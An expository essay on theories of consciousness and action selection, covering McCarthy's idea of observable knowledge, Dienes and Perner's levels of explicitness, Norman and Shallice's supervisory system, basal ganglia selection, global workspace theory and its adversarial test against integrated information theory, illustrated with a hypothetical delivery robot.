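The model does not depend on logic. In 1997, McCarthy described consciousness more generally as a subset of an animal's or machine's memory, distinguished from the rest because many processes use only what is in it. He wanted it for practical reasons. *If consciousness didn't exist, we'd have to invent it* (1985), a note from his files, argues that robots will need something very like consciousness to live successfully among people.

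### Obeying a goal and observing it

McCarthy distinguishes obeying a stack of subgoals from observing it, and the difference matters in practice. The delivery robot's stack might hold "wait for the lift", then "go to the third floor", then "hand over the parcel". If the lift is out of order, a robot that merely obeys this stack waits forever, but one that can also observe it can form the sentence "I am waiting for the lift only in order to reach the third floor". If it also knows that the building has a ramp, it can conclude that it doesn't need to wait.

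McCarthy gave an example in which observing one's goals saves a lot of work. The task is to colour a map of the United States with four colours so that no two neighbouring states match. A program that takes the states in alphabetical order may reach one whose neighbours already use all four colours, and then it has to undo earlier choices. A program that examines its list of goals can notice that California has only three neighbours. Whatever colours they get, at least one is left over, so California can wait until the end. Once California is postponed, Arizona has only three other neighbours, so it can wait too. The program can postpone every state this way and then colour them all in reverse order, without undoing anything.

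A programmer could also build this trick into a map-colouring program, which would then use it without observing any goals. So colouring the map successfully is poor evidence that a program observes its goals. Better evidence would be a program that started postponing goals in another task, where nobody had supplied the trick.

### What "can observe" requires

McCarthy's texts suggest two different tests for conscious knowledge. In the abstract that he revised until 2002, McCarthy (1995) required only that the knowledge be observable. In the memory model, a sentence is in consciousness only while it is in the special part of memory. At the end of the table, the parcel's destination is observable but no longer in consciousness. The two tests do not conflict if we use "conscious knowledge" for what the actor can observe and "in mind" for what is currently in the conscious part of memory.

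It is better to define conscious knowledge as what the actor can observe than as what is currently in mind. A woman absorbed in a novel isn't thinking about the fact that Paris is in France, but she can use it as soon as she needs it. If knowledge were conscious only while it was in mind, nearly everything she knows would be unconscious. Her knowledge of geography would be in the same category as D.B.'s knowledge of a letter in his blind field, although she can use hers for any purpose and he needs somebody to make him guess.

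McCarthy called an agent "subaware" of a fact if the fact is a precondition for some action and the agent would think about whether the fact holds when considering that action. For example, a man watching television isn't thinking about whether he has his car keys, but when it occurs to him to drive to the shop, he thinks of them without searching his memory. Other facts come to mind only after a deliberate search, and some searches fail.

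A forgotten name is harder to classify. Suppose a man can't recall a former neighbour's name at three o'clock, however hard he tries, but it comes to him at five. He still had the information at three, since he would have recognised the name if someone had said it. But "can observe" would mean very little if it covered everything an actor might observe under some conditions. A blindsight patient, for example, could learn what his brain registers by asking a scientist with the right equipment. "Can" should therefore cover only what the actor could bring to mind by its own means in its present situation. By that standard, the man did not consciously know the name at three o'clock, though he may well have consciously known that he knew it.

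On this account, whether an actor can observe a piece of knowledge depends on circumstances. Some people can recall a telephone number only with the phone in their hand, so they can observe that knowledge only then. Observability also comes in degrees, because a name recalled after a minute's effort is less available than one recalled at once. These are reasons to expect borderline cases, as with Block's grades of access.

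A skilled driver's knowledge of a route contains both kinds. McCarthy imagined Pat, who is driving to work out of habit and could presumably get there without much awareness that he is doing so. Then he becomes aware that he needs cigarettes and that he is about to pass a shop that sells them. In lightly tidied notation, McCarthy wrote:

Aware(Pat, Driving(Job), s) ∧ Aware(Pat, Needs(Cigarettes), s) ∧ Aware(Pat, AboutToPass(CigaretteStore), s) → Occurs(StopAt(CigaretteStore), s)

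If Pat is aware of all three facts in situation s, he stops at the shop. The fact that he is driving to work was conscious knowledge all along, because he could have brought it to mind at any moment, but he combines it with other facts only now. His knowledge of how far to turn the wheel at each bend is probably different. If he can use it only for steering, it is unconscious, even though it belongs to the same skill.

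### Does observation ever have to stop?

On McCarthy's account, observing a piece of conscious knowledge produces further conscious knowledge about it. The actor can observe this new knowledge too, which produces still more, so the series seems to have no end.

If observation happened automatically in a robot whose consciousness had room for only three sentences, "the battery is low" would bring in "I know that the battery is low", which would bring in "I know that I know that the battery is low". The next sentence in the series would push "the battery is low" out of consciousness, and the robot would think about its own knowledge instead of looking for a socket.

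Observing only on demand solves this problem. The criterion requires only that the robot be able to observe each item, so the robot can form a sentence about its own knowledge when a task calls for one and otherwise continue the delivery.

But the definition also contains a regress, which observing on demand does not remove. If an item is conscious because observing it would produce conscious knowledge, then that knowledge is conscious because observing it would produce more conscious knowledge, and the definition never reaches any other condition. A machine could be able to copy any record into a log, and any log entry into another log, without any other process using the logs. Every item in it would be observable, as would every result of observing one, but the machine couldn't draw any conclusions about its battery.

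The memory model avoids a regress of observations because it requires only that the result of an observation arrive where the actor's reasoning can use it. An engineer can check this without asking whether the actor could also observe that result. An actor could therefore have conscious knowledge of the world without being able to think about its own knowledge.

### The debugger objection

In *Crude, Cheesy, Second-Rate Consciousness*, Bryson argued that computers already have access to their own states, citing debugging software as an example. Bryson added that if perfect memory and recall were enough for consciousness, a video recorder would be conscious.

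On this definition, knowledge is conscious only if the actor's own reasoning can read it, so a programmer reading it with a debugger is not enough. A program can hold knowledge without holding any knowledge about it. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) was willing to say that a thermostat has beliefs, but he observed that the machines people had found it useful to build rarely had beliefs about their beliefs.

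McCarthy mentioned that reason maintenance systems come close to observing their own knowledge. Such a system stores a "pedigree" for each belief, a record of the beliefs it was derived from. Suppose a robot believes that the socket in the lobby works because the caretaker said so. If the robot learns that the caretaker was talking about a different building, the system uses the pedigree to withdraw the belief about the socket. But the systems McCarthy had in mind did not keep pedigrees as sentences that could be used in reasoning, and they had no routine that could inspect the pedigrees and produce such sentences. A robot with one of these systems can therefore use its stored reasons but can't observe them. For example, it could not notice that half of its plan relied on a careless caretaker and decide to check the socket first.

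A harder test of the reply is a case in which the program itself reads the memory. As McCarthy pointed out, engineers can make every component of a machine's memory readable by the machine's own program. Suppose they do this for the battery robot, so that its planner can look up any address and find, say, that address 4711 holds the number 109. The planner then has conscious knowledge of what address 4711 holds, but it still can't conclude that it should charge unless it also knows that this number is the battery's voltage in tenths of a volt. So the planner has to read the information in a form that connects with the rest of what it knows. McCarthy made the related point that people can observe their intentions but not the more basic states of their brains.

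Even reading in a suitable form may not be enough. McCarthy described a reasoning program that runs a theorem prover written by somebody else. The program looks through the prover's intermediate results and restarts it with different settings if too many are redundant. If the program only counts the redundant results and restarts the prover above some limit, the count plays the same role as the voltage in the charger circuit, because it can trigger only one response. McCarthy would have liked SNARK, a theorem prover by Mark Stickel, to observe that it was slow because it kept proving equivalent lemmas. A program that stored this observation as a sentence in its memory could restart, ask for help, warn its user about the delay or pick an easier problem.

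The reply therefore holds, provided the actor can use what it reads for more than one built-in response. Being able to attach a debugger to a program is rarely enough to meet this condition. An engineer could write a program that meets it, but only by adding something that ordinary software lacks, so the criterion would not be trivial.

Bryson instead suggested that self-awareness seems important to consciousness only because people are unaware of so much of themselves, and that a key feature of consciousness is a bottleneck, which makes some part of an otherwise uniform whole special. McCarthy's model also has a bottleneck, since new sentences push out old ones. If a robot's conscious part is large enough to hold everything it knows, all of its knowledge is conscious by the test of observability, but on Bryson's view the robot lacks a key attribute of consciousness, because no part of its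 knowledge gets special treatment. A bottleneck may explain why people and robots have to be selective about what they think of, but it doesn't seem necessary for distinguishing the knowledge an actor can observe from the knowledge it can't.

### Content, attitude and self

In *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, Dienes and Perner (1998) object to defining unconscious knowledge as inaccessible knowledge, because the definition leaves unclear in what way the knowledge is inaccessible. They argue that all knowledge must be accessible in some way, or it would not count as knowledge. The charger circuit, for example, has access to the voltage. They instead classify knowledge by how much of it the actor represents explicitly. An actor represents a fact explicitly if it has an internal state whose function is to indicate exactly that fact.

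Take the knowledge that somebody expresses by saying "I know that this is a cat". It has a content (this is a cat), an attitude toward the content (knowing, as opposed to guessing or wishing) and a holder of the attitude (I). The content has parts of its own. Applied to the battery robot, the steps look like this:

| What the robot represents explicitly | Example | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
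| A property | "Low battery" | Influencing related responses |
| The property as belonging to a particular thing | "This battery is low" | Telling one battery from another |
| That this is a fact, and when | "It is a fact that this battery is low now" | Separating what is so from what was so, or might be |
| The attitude | "It is known that this battery is low" | Separating knowledge from guesses |
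| The holder of the attitude | "I know that this battery is low" | Separating its own knowledge from other people's |

According to Dienes and Perner, an actor that represents any of these explicitly must also represent everything above it in the table. For instance, it can't judge that it knows a fact unless it can judge whether the fact holds. The order applies only within a single representation, so an actor may have one representation that covers every row of the table and another, on a related matter, that covers only the first.

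The first row fits experiments on subliminal perception. If the word "doctor" appears for about 10 milliseconds and a pattern then covers it, people are quicker to recognise "nurse" as a word. Dienes and Perner suggest that these people represent the property, the word "doctor", without representing that any such word appeared on the screen. Strangely, this implies that someone in this state should be able to use the property to answer "Which colour word was it?", but the property would not naturally give them an answer to "Was there a word at all?". Anthony Marcel had found that people needed longer to detect a word than to judge what it looked like or meant, but attempts to repeat this finding had only partial success. Dienes and Perner think the reason may be that some later researchers asked which word it was when they meant to measure detection. They proposed this after the results were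 known, so an experiment that varied only the question would test it better.

The same scheme explains what a procedure lacks. A program can store the sentence "every human is mortal" and consult it when needed, or it can have a routine that adds "is mortal" to the record of every human it meets. Both programs will conclude that Socrates is mortal. But the routine doesn't represent the rule as a fact, so the second program can't suppose that the rule is false or compare it with other evidence. Dienes and Perner consider the objection that a routine could learn from its mistakes. They reply that negative feedback would make it less likely to draw the same conclusion in future, but wouldn't challenge the conclusion it had already drawn.

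They hold that knowledge is conscious only if the actor explicitly represents the content, the attitude and the self, or is able to. They adopt the philosopher Peter Carruthers's version, in which it is enough that the actor could form a thought about its own state. This resembles McCarthy's use of "observable". Forming such a thought is often easy. An actor that accepts that the battery is low, and has the concept of knowledge, can conclude "I know that the battery is low" without inspecting anything inside itself.

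The two criteria will usually give the same result for an adult human. They give different results for an actor that can use the fact that its battery is low in planning but has no concept of knowing. Under McCarthy's memory model, this actor's knowledge of the battery is conscious because the fact can enter its reasoning. On Dienes and Perner's account, the knowledge is explicit in content but not conscious, because the actor cannot represent itself as knowing anything. The choice of criterion matters most for animals and simple robots. McCarthy's seems more useful for explaining what a robot can do about a low battery, since a concept of knowledge would not help it find a socket. Such a concept would help the robot in other ways, such as deciding whether to trust its sensor.

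### Turning a skill into something observable

The philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith distinguished knowledge that is merely in a system from knowledge that is also available to the system. A neural network that has learned a task contains knowledge in its connections, but in the networks they discussed, this knowledge stayed implicit in how the network worked. They held that such a network stops learning there, whereas a human learner goes on to describe the skill to herself in new terms, a process Karmiloff-Smith called representational redescription. Dennett (1993), in *Learning & Labeling*, thought their paper made clear the need for a model of a mind that, in their words, "enriches itself from within by re-representing the knowledge that it has already represented".

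A robot that has learned by trial and error to dock with its charger could do something similar. Its skill consists of thousands of numbers in a network, and its planner can start the docking routine but can't take it apart. A second program could run the routine from many different positions, without moving the wheels, and record what the routine would do. It might write into the robot's memory that the routine slows down 30 centimetres from the charger and always swings in from the left. The network would still do the docking as before, but the planner could use these sentences to ask someone to move a chair on the left, or to plan a shorter approach when time is limited.

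Redescription leaves the network unchanged, so it adds new knowledge rather than making the old knowledge observable. The new knowledge can be wrong. If the second program tried too few positions, the robot may believe that it always swings in from the left when it sometimes comes from the right. People could make the same mistake when they describe their own skills. If Pat imagines his drive to work and lists the turns, he can reason about the list, but it may not match what he does at the wheel.

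Karmiloff-Smith looked for redescription in children's drawings. She asked children to draw a house, and then a house that could not exist. Younger children mostly changed the size or shape of some part, or left a part out. Older children also moved parts around or borrowed them from other things, for example by giving a house wings. She inferred that the younger children had a fixed routine for drawing houses and could not yet access the parts of that routine. The results fit her theory, but older children might also add wings because they better understand what the experimenter wants, or because they have seen more cartoons.

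As Dienes and Perner note, Karmiloff-Smith argued that knowledge becomes explicit in several steps before it becomes conscious. Knowledge may therefore be available to another process in the actor while the actor still can't report it. If the robot's notes about docking went only to a program that schedules maintenance, they would in some sense be available to the system, but by the test of observability they would remain unconscious until the planner could read them too. "Available to the system" has the same weakness as "accessible", because it doesn't specify which part of the system must have the information.

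### Turning a rule into a habit

Practice can work in the opposite direction. A new delivery robot might store the rule "slow down on wet floors" as a sentence. Each time its sensor detects water, the planner has to find the rule, check that it applies and conclude that the robot should slow down. If this happens every day, building a direct link from the sensor to the motor would save time. Dienes and Perner point to the same advantage of procedures, that they don't have to search a large store of facts.

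The robot can keep both the sentence and the link, so that it slows down automatically and can still explain why. But the two can come to conflict. If the robot gets new tyres that grip well in the wet, an engineer can quickly correct the sentence, but the robot will keep slowing down until somebody changes the link. An overtrained rat similarly keeps pressing a lever for food it would refuse to eat.

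Bryson sees something like this in an experiment with rhesus monkeys by Rapp, Kansky and Eichenbaum. The monkeys learned to choose the earlier item in each adjacent pair of a series from A to F (A over B, B over C, and so on). They could then choose correctly between items that had never appeared together, such as B and D. Young monkeys hesitated longer when two items were close together in the series. Old monkeys were just as accurate, were faster on every pair and showed no such difference. Because of a mistake in the design, the experimenters rewarded choices between B and D at random. The young monkeys began choosing randomly between the two, while the old ones kept choosing B.

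Bryson hypothesizes that the old monkeys were on "auto-pilot", and that hesitating gives the brain time to search for a better action. She admits that this is a single experiment and that nobody can ask the monkeys what they were aware of. The groups also differed in age, and old monkeys might simply be slower to learn that a reward has changed. Even if the old monkeys were acting automatically, they may have had knowledge about B and D that they could observe but didn't consult.

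Bryson describes evidence that a man had lost access to a rule he still followed. Henry Molaison, long known as H.M., could no longer form lasting memories of events after surgeons removed the hippocampus on both sides of his brain to treat severe epilepsy. Experimenters told him to push a button whenever a light came on, and gave him a penny each time he did. After a while they distracted him by asking him to count his pennies, and he then said he didn't know what the apparatus was for. But when the light came on, he pushed the button. When they asked him why, he said, "I don't know."

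Molaison started with a verbal rule, which he must have understood in order to follow it. With practice he learned to link the light to the button, and the distraction was enough to make him forget the rule. His knowledge became unconscious because he forgot the rule, not because practice had made his response automatic. Most people would have kept both the rule and the link, so they could have pushed the button without thinking and still explained why.

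## The central decision mechanism

An actor can often do any of several things but only one at a time, and the central decision mechanism chooses which one it does. In McCarthy's logical robot, reasoning makes this choice, because the robot acts deliberately when it infers that it should do something. In *Concepts of Logical AI*, McCarthy (2000) added that the robot infers that a course of action is appropriate for achieving its goals.

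These inferences must be provisional, because the robot never knows everything that could matter. If the delivery robot concludes that it should take the lift and then reads a notice that the lift is out of order, it has to withdraw its conclusion. In ordinary mathematical logic, a new fact can add conclusions but never remove any. McCarthy's robot therefore needs "nonmonotonic" reasoning, in which new facts can also remove conclusions.

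To choose between the lift and the ramp, the robot supposes that it takes the lift, works out what would follow, and then does the same for the ramp. In McCarthy's terms, it treats its own outputs as free variables. While it compares its options, it doesn't consider how it is deciding. This is sensible, because otherwise it would have to predict its decision before making it.

### Bids and reasons

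Unlike McCarthy's robot, the battery robot has a charger circuit that can take over its wheels, so something has to determine whether the circuit or the planner controls them.

Some stimulus-response links never conflict with other signals. For example, a robot's fan may start whenever its motor gets hot, and the robot may use the fan for nothing else. The charger circuit's signal can conflict with the planner's, because the wheels can't turn two ways at once. An engineer could build the robot so that the stronger signal wins. The low voltage then affects the decision only by strengthening a signal, which we can call a bid. The sentence "the battery is low" can instead be a reason. The planner can combine it with the fact that there is a socket in the lobby and reach a conclusion that neither fact supports alone.

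By this distinction, the robot whose charger circuit always wins knows the voltage only unconsciously. The voltage determines what the whole robot does, but it reaches the central decision mechanism only as a bid, and nothing in the robot can combine it with other facts. Block's slug may also have only unconscious knowledge if what it senses just makes one movement or another more likely. So knowledge is conscious only if the information reaches the central decision mechanism and the actor can use it there as a reason.

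Self-conscious knowledge can supply reasons too. Suppose the delivery robot needs to know whether the socket in the lobby is free. It could search its memory for a long time without finding out. McCarthy expected that a robot would often have to conclude that it can't answer a question from the information in its memory and must look elsewhere. He wanted robots to be able to reach this conclusion by reasoning, so he wanted them to represent their own mental situations. These situations change whenever the robot observes or infers something. The robot would then stop searching its memory and drive to the lobby to look.

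Conscious knowledge can also come to mind too late. In the draft chapter *Consciousness*, Minsky (2005) imagined Joan, who is halfway across a street when she hears a car coming. She is unsure whether to go on or turn back, but she doesn't want to be late, so she sprints. She remembers her injured knee only afterwards. She could have recalled the injury at almost any other moment, and it was a good reason not to sprint, but it played no part in her decision.

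### Routine and supervision

In 1986, the psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice proposed that people settle most conflicts between actions without deliberating. In their model, a person has many learned routines, or schemas, such as one for turning at a certain junction. The surroundings activate some of these schemas. Those that need the same part of the body inhibit each other, and the most active one runs. Norman and Shallice called this process contention scheduling.

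A second system, the supervisory attentional system, deals with situations in which routine is likely to fail, such as unfamiliar tasks, dangerous tasks, and tasks in which a person has to resist a habit. It affects movement only indirectly, by strengthening or weakening schemas, which then compete as usual to control the muscles.

The woman who drives to her old office by mistake is an example. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the junction activates the schema for turning left to 0.8 and the schema for going straight on to 0.5. If she is thinking about her new job, the supervisory system adds 0.4 to going straight on, which wins by 0.9 to 0.8. If a telephone call occupies her at the junction, the supervisory system doesn't add the 0.4, and she turns left. She knows in both cases that she has changed jobs, but on this model even a very good reason for going straight on can change her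 route only by making that schema the stronger one.

Some patients with frontal lobe damage behave much as this model would suggest if the supervisory system were weak. The neurologist François Lhermitte described patients who picked up and used objects in front of them without being asked. Seeing a comb was apparently enough to start the combing routine.

In *A Role for Consciousness in Action Selection*, Bryson (2012) accepts that people attend to unfamiliar and surprising things, but she points out a problem with Norman and Shallice's further claim that people use special attention when a task is particularly important to get right. Skilled athletes and musicians report being more accurate when they don't attend to detail. A defender could reply that a pianist in a concert may still need special attention to recover from a wrong note, even if attending to each finger would make her play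 worse.

Norman and Shallice also have to explain how the supervisory system in their model makes its own choices. If it needed another supervisor, the explanation would never end. Minsky quotes with approval the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answer to such regresses. Dennett argues that a theory can include a decision-maker inside the head as long as it is less capable than the whole person, and that a theorist makes progress by replacing one clever agent with a committee of ignorant ones. To use this answer, Norman and Shallice would have to divide supervision into simpler jobs, such as detecting an error or holding a goal in memory.

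### A selector in the basal ganglia

Peter Redgrave, Tony Prescott and Kevin Gurney argued in 1999 that vertebrates have a central selector in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. On their account, the systems that produce actions such as feeding or fleeing send signals to the basal ganglia. The strength of each signal, its salience, reflects how urgent the action is. The basal ganglia normally inhibit the circuits that would carry out any of these actions. When one signal is clearly the strongest, they lift the inhibition from the corresponding action and keep it on the others.

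One of their arguments for a central selector is that it needs fewer connections. If ten systems inhibited each other directly, each would need a connection to the other nine, which makes 90 connections. With a central selector, each system needs one connection to the selector and one back, which makes 20. If evolution then adds an eleventh system, direct inhibition requires another 20 connections, but the selector requires only two.

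A selector also has to avoid dithering. Suppose the delivery robot's bid for charging is 0.51 and its bid for delivering the parcel is 0.50. It sets off toward the charger, but after a metre the parcel's destination turns out to be slightly closer than estimated, and the delivery bid becomes the higher one. The robot could keep turning round until its battery runs out. If the selector adds 0.1 to the bid for whatever the robot is already doing, the robot will change course only when another bid is more than 0.1 higher.

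The basal ganglia would be central because bids from all over the brain meet there. But a bid may contain very little of the information behind it when it arrives. Hunger, a predator's shadow and a promise to meet a friend must all be converted into amounts of salience so that the basal ganglia can compare them. A fish has basal ganglia too, and if this theory is correct, they determine what the whole fish does, whether or not the fish can use any of its information as a reason.

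The basal ganglia may not do all the selecting. The neuroscientist Paul Cisek has argued that possible movements also compete in the cortical areas that prepare them, while signals from other regions, including the basal ganglia, bias the competition. On that view, one region may nearly complete a choice before another finishes it.

### Which controller to trust

A selector needs some way to compare a habit with a plan. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain compares their uncertainty. In their model, a planning controller predicts the outcomes of actions and works out their value, while a habit controller looks up a stored value, like Q in the earlier example. For each action, the brain relies on the controller with the less uncertain estimate.

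The planner learns quickly. A rat needs only a few presses to learn that the lever brings food, and it can use this fact in any later prediction. But searching through possible outcomes introduces errors that practice doesn't remove. The stored value starts out very uncertain because each experience changes it only a little. After enough practice, it can be more reliable than the planner because looking it up requires no search.

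The following formulas are an illustration with invented numbers, which put the change of control between the 100 and 500 rewarded presses that Adams compared. They are much simpler than the calculations in the actual model. If n is the number of rewarded presses so far,

planner's uncertainty = 4 + 100/n

habit's uncertainty = 1 + 1,000/n

| Rewarded presses | Planner's uncertainty | Habit's uncertainty | What controls the lever press |
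|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 101 | Planner |
| 100 | 5 | 11 | Planner |
| 300 | 4.3 | 4.3 | Either |
| 500 | 4.2 | 3 | Habit |

If an experimenter now devalues the food, a rat that has made 100 presses will stop pressing, but a rat that has made 500 will continue. The second rat's stored value is wrong but no more uncertain than before. A mechanism that selects the less uncertain controller therefore does not always select the more accurate one.

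The model also explains why some actions take longer to become habits. Suppose that in the illustration each step of the planner's search adds 2 to its uncertainty. Pressing the lever is two steps from eating, which gives the 4 in the formula. Going to the food tray is one step away, so its formula starts with 2. If everything else stays the same, pressing the lever becomes a habit after 300 rewards, and going to the tray becomes one after 900. Daw and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to explain why rats may stop going to the tray for food they no longer want but keep pressing the lever.

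The rats that stayed sensitive to devaluation after earning food about 1,054 times are harder to explain by practice alone. They couldn't predict which tones would bring food, which may have kept their stored values uncertain. But unpredictable food should also make a planner less certain, so this explanation works only if the unpredictability affects the stored values more than the planner.

Alternatively, the brain may not compare uncertainties at all. A strict stimulus-response link contains no estimate of value that could be uncertain. In the model by Miller and colleagues, the planner has more influence when the animal's actions make a large difference to reward, and habits have more influence when they are strong. This resembles Dickinson's idea that habits take over once an animal stops experiencing a relation between its actions and rewards.

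If Daw and colleagues are right, the brain uses information about how good its own knowledge is. This is metacognition, the monitoring or control of one's own cognitive processes, but it doesn't have to be self-conscious knowledge. A circuit can compare two variances without producing anything the rat could use to conclude that it should explore the lever further.

### The global workspace

Neither kind of selector explains how a reason gets from the part of the brain that has it to the parts that need it. In *A cognitive theory of consciousness*, the psychologist Baars (1988) proposed that specialised unconscious processors share a global workspace, which works like a blackboard. The workspace can hold little at once, but every processor can potentially read its contents.

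Suppose the battery robot has separate programs for planning routes, scheduling deliveries, talking to people and moving its arm. If its battery sensor reports only to the route planner, the robot may head for the lobby while the talking program promises somebody a delivery in five minutes. If "the battery is low" enters a workspace instead, every program receives it, so the scheduler can move the delivery to the afternoon and the talking program can apologise. The robot's designers don't have to predict which programs will need the information.

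Something also has to determine what enters the workspace. Minsky quotes a version by Baars and James Newman in which the processors are an audience of experts watching a stage. The experts form coalitions and vote on which information gets attention immediately and which goes "back to committee". Most of the work happens off the stage. Selection therefore happens at least twice, once when information enters the workspace and again when the agent chooses an action.

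This means the workspace supplies reasons more than it makes decisions. Baars opens his first chapter with William James's remark that consciousness looks like an organ for "steering a nervous system grown too complex to regulate itself". But his chapter on the functions of consciousness lists decision-making as one of nine, alongside recruiting processors, setting priorities, learning and self-monitoring. In the preface to the 2011 edition, he complains that many discussions of his theory cover only one of the five conditions he thinks may be necessary for a conscious event. His models require, for example, that conscious content be informative, meaning that the system must adapt to it in some way. A message that no longer requires adaptation should fade from consciousness, as the details of a drive do when the route becomes familiar.

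Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and their colleagues developed the workspace idea into a theory about the brain. According to their global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when networks that connect distant parts of the cortex suddenly amplify and broadcast it, an event they call ignition. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important in these networks.

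### A test against a rival theory

The Cogitate Consortium tested this theory against integrated information theory, which holds that a network is conscious to the extent that it can influence itself as a whole. A quantity called phi measures this influence, and supporters of integrated information theory think phi is probably highest in a zone at the back of the cortex. In their view, consciousness does not require broadcasting to the prefrontal cortex.

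*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Supporters of both theories agreed on the experiment, the predictions and the criteria for failure before anyone collected the data, and neutral researchers carried out the study. Of the 256 participants, 120 lay in magnetic resonance scanners, which show where the brain is active. The researchers measured the brain's magnetic fields in another 102 to time the activity precisely, and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of the other 34, who had epilepsy.

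All participants saw clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for half a second, one second or one and a half seconds. The pictures showed their subjects from the front, the left or the right. In each block, participants watched for two particular targets. When the targets were a face and an object, letters were irrelevant to the task, though participants still saw them. In other blocks, the letters and letter-like shapes were relevant and the faces and objects were not. This let the researchers look for brain activity that occurs when a person sees something, whether or not they have to act on it.

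| Question | Workspace prediction | Integrated information prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which regions carry information about what people see? | The prefrontal cortex carries it | The back of the cortex carries it, and the prefrontal cortex adds nothing | Both carried the picture's category. Only the back reliably carried its orientation. Adding prefrontal signals didn't help. |
| How long does the activity last? | A burst in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | There was a prefrontal burst at the start but not at the end. Information about category lasted at the back, but information about orientation didn't. |
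| Which regions synchronise? | The prefrontal cortex briefly synchronises with areas that respond to the category | Those areas stay synchronised with early visual areas | The agreed measure supported neither prediction. An exploratory measure found brief links, including the prefrontal ones. |

A computer using signals from electrodes at the back of the brain could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy (chance was 50%). With the prefrontal electrodes, its accuracy was about 70%, and only for a few tenths of a second. It could identify the orientation of a face with about 95% accuracy from the back electrodes, but did no better than chance (33%) from the prefrontal ones. Magnetic recordings of the prefrontal cortex gave 35% accuracy for orientation, slightly above chance, but the signal may have leaked from other regions.

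The clearest failure for workspace theory was the missing burst when a blank screen replaced the picture. The person's experience changes at that point, so the workspace should update. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts, one when the picture appeared and one when it disappeared. The method could detect this pattern, since it found it at ten electrodes in visual areas. A less restricted search later found one prefrontal electrode with two bursts, but they came earlier than the theory predicts.

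The most direct failure for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchronisation at the back of the cortex. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the exploratory analysis had only 12 electrodes in early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The theory met the agreed criteria for how long activity should last, but only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex recorded activity that tracked how long the picture was shown.

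*Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that neither theory's central prediction held up fully, and that the more important lesson concerns how researchers measure consciousness. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. They tested each theory's prediction about where in the brain its mechanism is located, and supporters of either theory could change the location while keeping the underlying idea.

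The results bear less directly on how people make decisions, because participants never needed a picture's orientation for their task. They could presumably have reported it if asked, so by the test of observability they had conscious knowledge of it, even if their brains didn't broadcast it to the prefrontal cortex. An actor can leave information where it is until it needs it for a decision. This would be compatible with a workspace that supplies reasons on demand, but not with one that contains everything a person experiences.

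The human study could not record from single cells, so more detailed evidence may come from other animals. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the two theories in non-human primates and mice.

### Managing one's own thinking

A workspace can give the planner reasons for choosing the lift or the ramp, but a robot may also need to decide whether to keep planning. The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman divided the design of a mind into three layers partly to separate these tasks. Reactive processes respond to a situation without considering alternatives. Deliberative processes build descriptions of possible futures and compare them. Self-managing processes, which he called meta-management, monitor and redirect mental processes, including deliberation.

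In the delivery robot, a reactive process would stop the wheels when the bumper touched something, and a deliberative process would compare the lift with the ramp. A self-managing process might detect that the robot had compared the same two routes three times without new information, and make it pick one. In Sloman's design, all three layers ran at the same time and affected each other. He added fast alarm mechanisms that could interrupt the rest, so a robot near the top of a staircase could stop before finishing its plan.

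The layers fit the three kinds of knowledge only roughly. Deliberation needs reasons, so it uses conscious knowledge. Self-management uses self-conscious knowledge if the robot forms a record such as "I have compared these routes before" and can reason with it. But a timer that ends deliberation after 20 seconds would also be a form of self-management, and the robot would not need to know anything about its own thinking to use it.

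Minsky proposed detectors, which he called "Critics", that act somewhat like an alarm for thinking. They respond when a person fails to reach a goal or gets stuck, and they start slower processes that use verbal descriptions, recent memories and models of the self. In words, the result would be something like "Now I should make myself concentrate". He suggested that people sometimes use "conscious" for whatever starts this kind of thinking. A Critic could be very simple, since it only has to detect trouble, not fix it.

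Minsky also quotes Sloman's objection to looking for the function of consciousness as a whole. Perception, learning, attention control and self-monitoring are different abilities, so there may be no single explanation of what they are for or how they evolved. The same objection applies to the central decision mechanism, because different machinery may start a plan, stop it and choose between its results.

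### The case against a centre

The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots without a central planner. He designed them in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and ran continuously. In an early robot, one layer avoided obstacles, another made the robot wander, and a third sent it toward distant places. A higher layer could block or replace some of the signals in a lower one, but no part of the robot held a complete description of the world or chose among plans.

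One example was Herbert, a robot that Jonathan Connell built in Brooks's laboratory to collect empty drink cans from offices. When Herbert had lined itself up with a can, the program that controlled its arm detected that the wheels had stopped turning and began to reach, without any message from the program that steered the wheels. This worked because Herbert normally stopped in front of a can. If the wheels stopped for some other reason, the arm would presumably start reaching too.

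Herbert shows that a robot can do a fairly complicated job without bringing all its information together in one place. But it had only one set of wheels, so it still needed a way to settle conflicts between its programs. A network between the programs and the motors did this by applying priorities that the engineers had fixed, rather than by weighing reasons. If somebody had told Herbert that one office was closed for cleaning, it could not have stored this fact or combined it with anything else. Brooks's robots are good evidence that acting sensibly doesn't require a centre, but much weaker evidence that an actor could use conscious knowledge without some shared store for it.

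Dennett objected to a centre on other grounds. He used the name "Cartesian Theater" for the idea that everything comes together at a place in the brain for an inner observer. He and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne developed an alternative, the multiple drafts model. In this model, the brain contains "a parallel stream of conflicting and continuously revised contents", but no definitive stream of consciousness.

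Dennett and Kinsbourne's best-known example is an illusion in which an experimenter briefly shows a red spot and then a green spot slightly to one side. People see a single spot that moves across and turns green on the way. But they can't have seen it turn green before the green spot appeared, unless they could predict its colour. Perhaps the brain delays the experience until the second spot has arrived. Or perhaps people first experience two separate spots, and the brain then replaces their memory of them. Dennett and Kinsbourne argued that there is no fact about which of these happens, since there is no point that information has to pass to become conscious.

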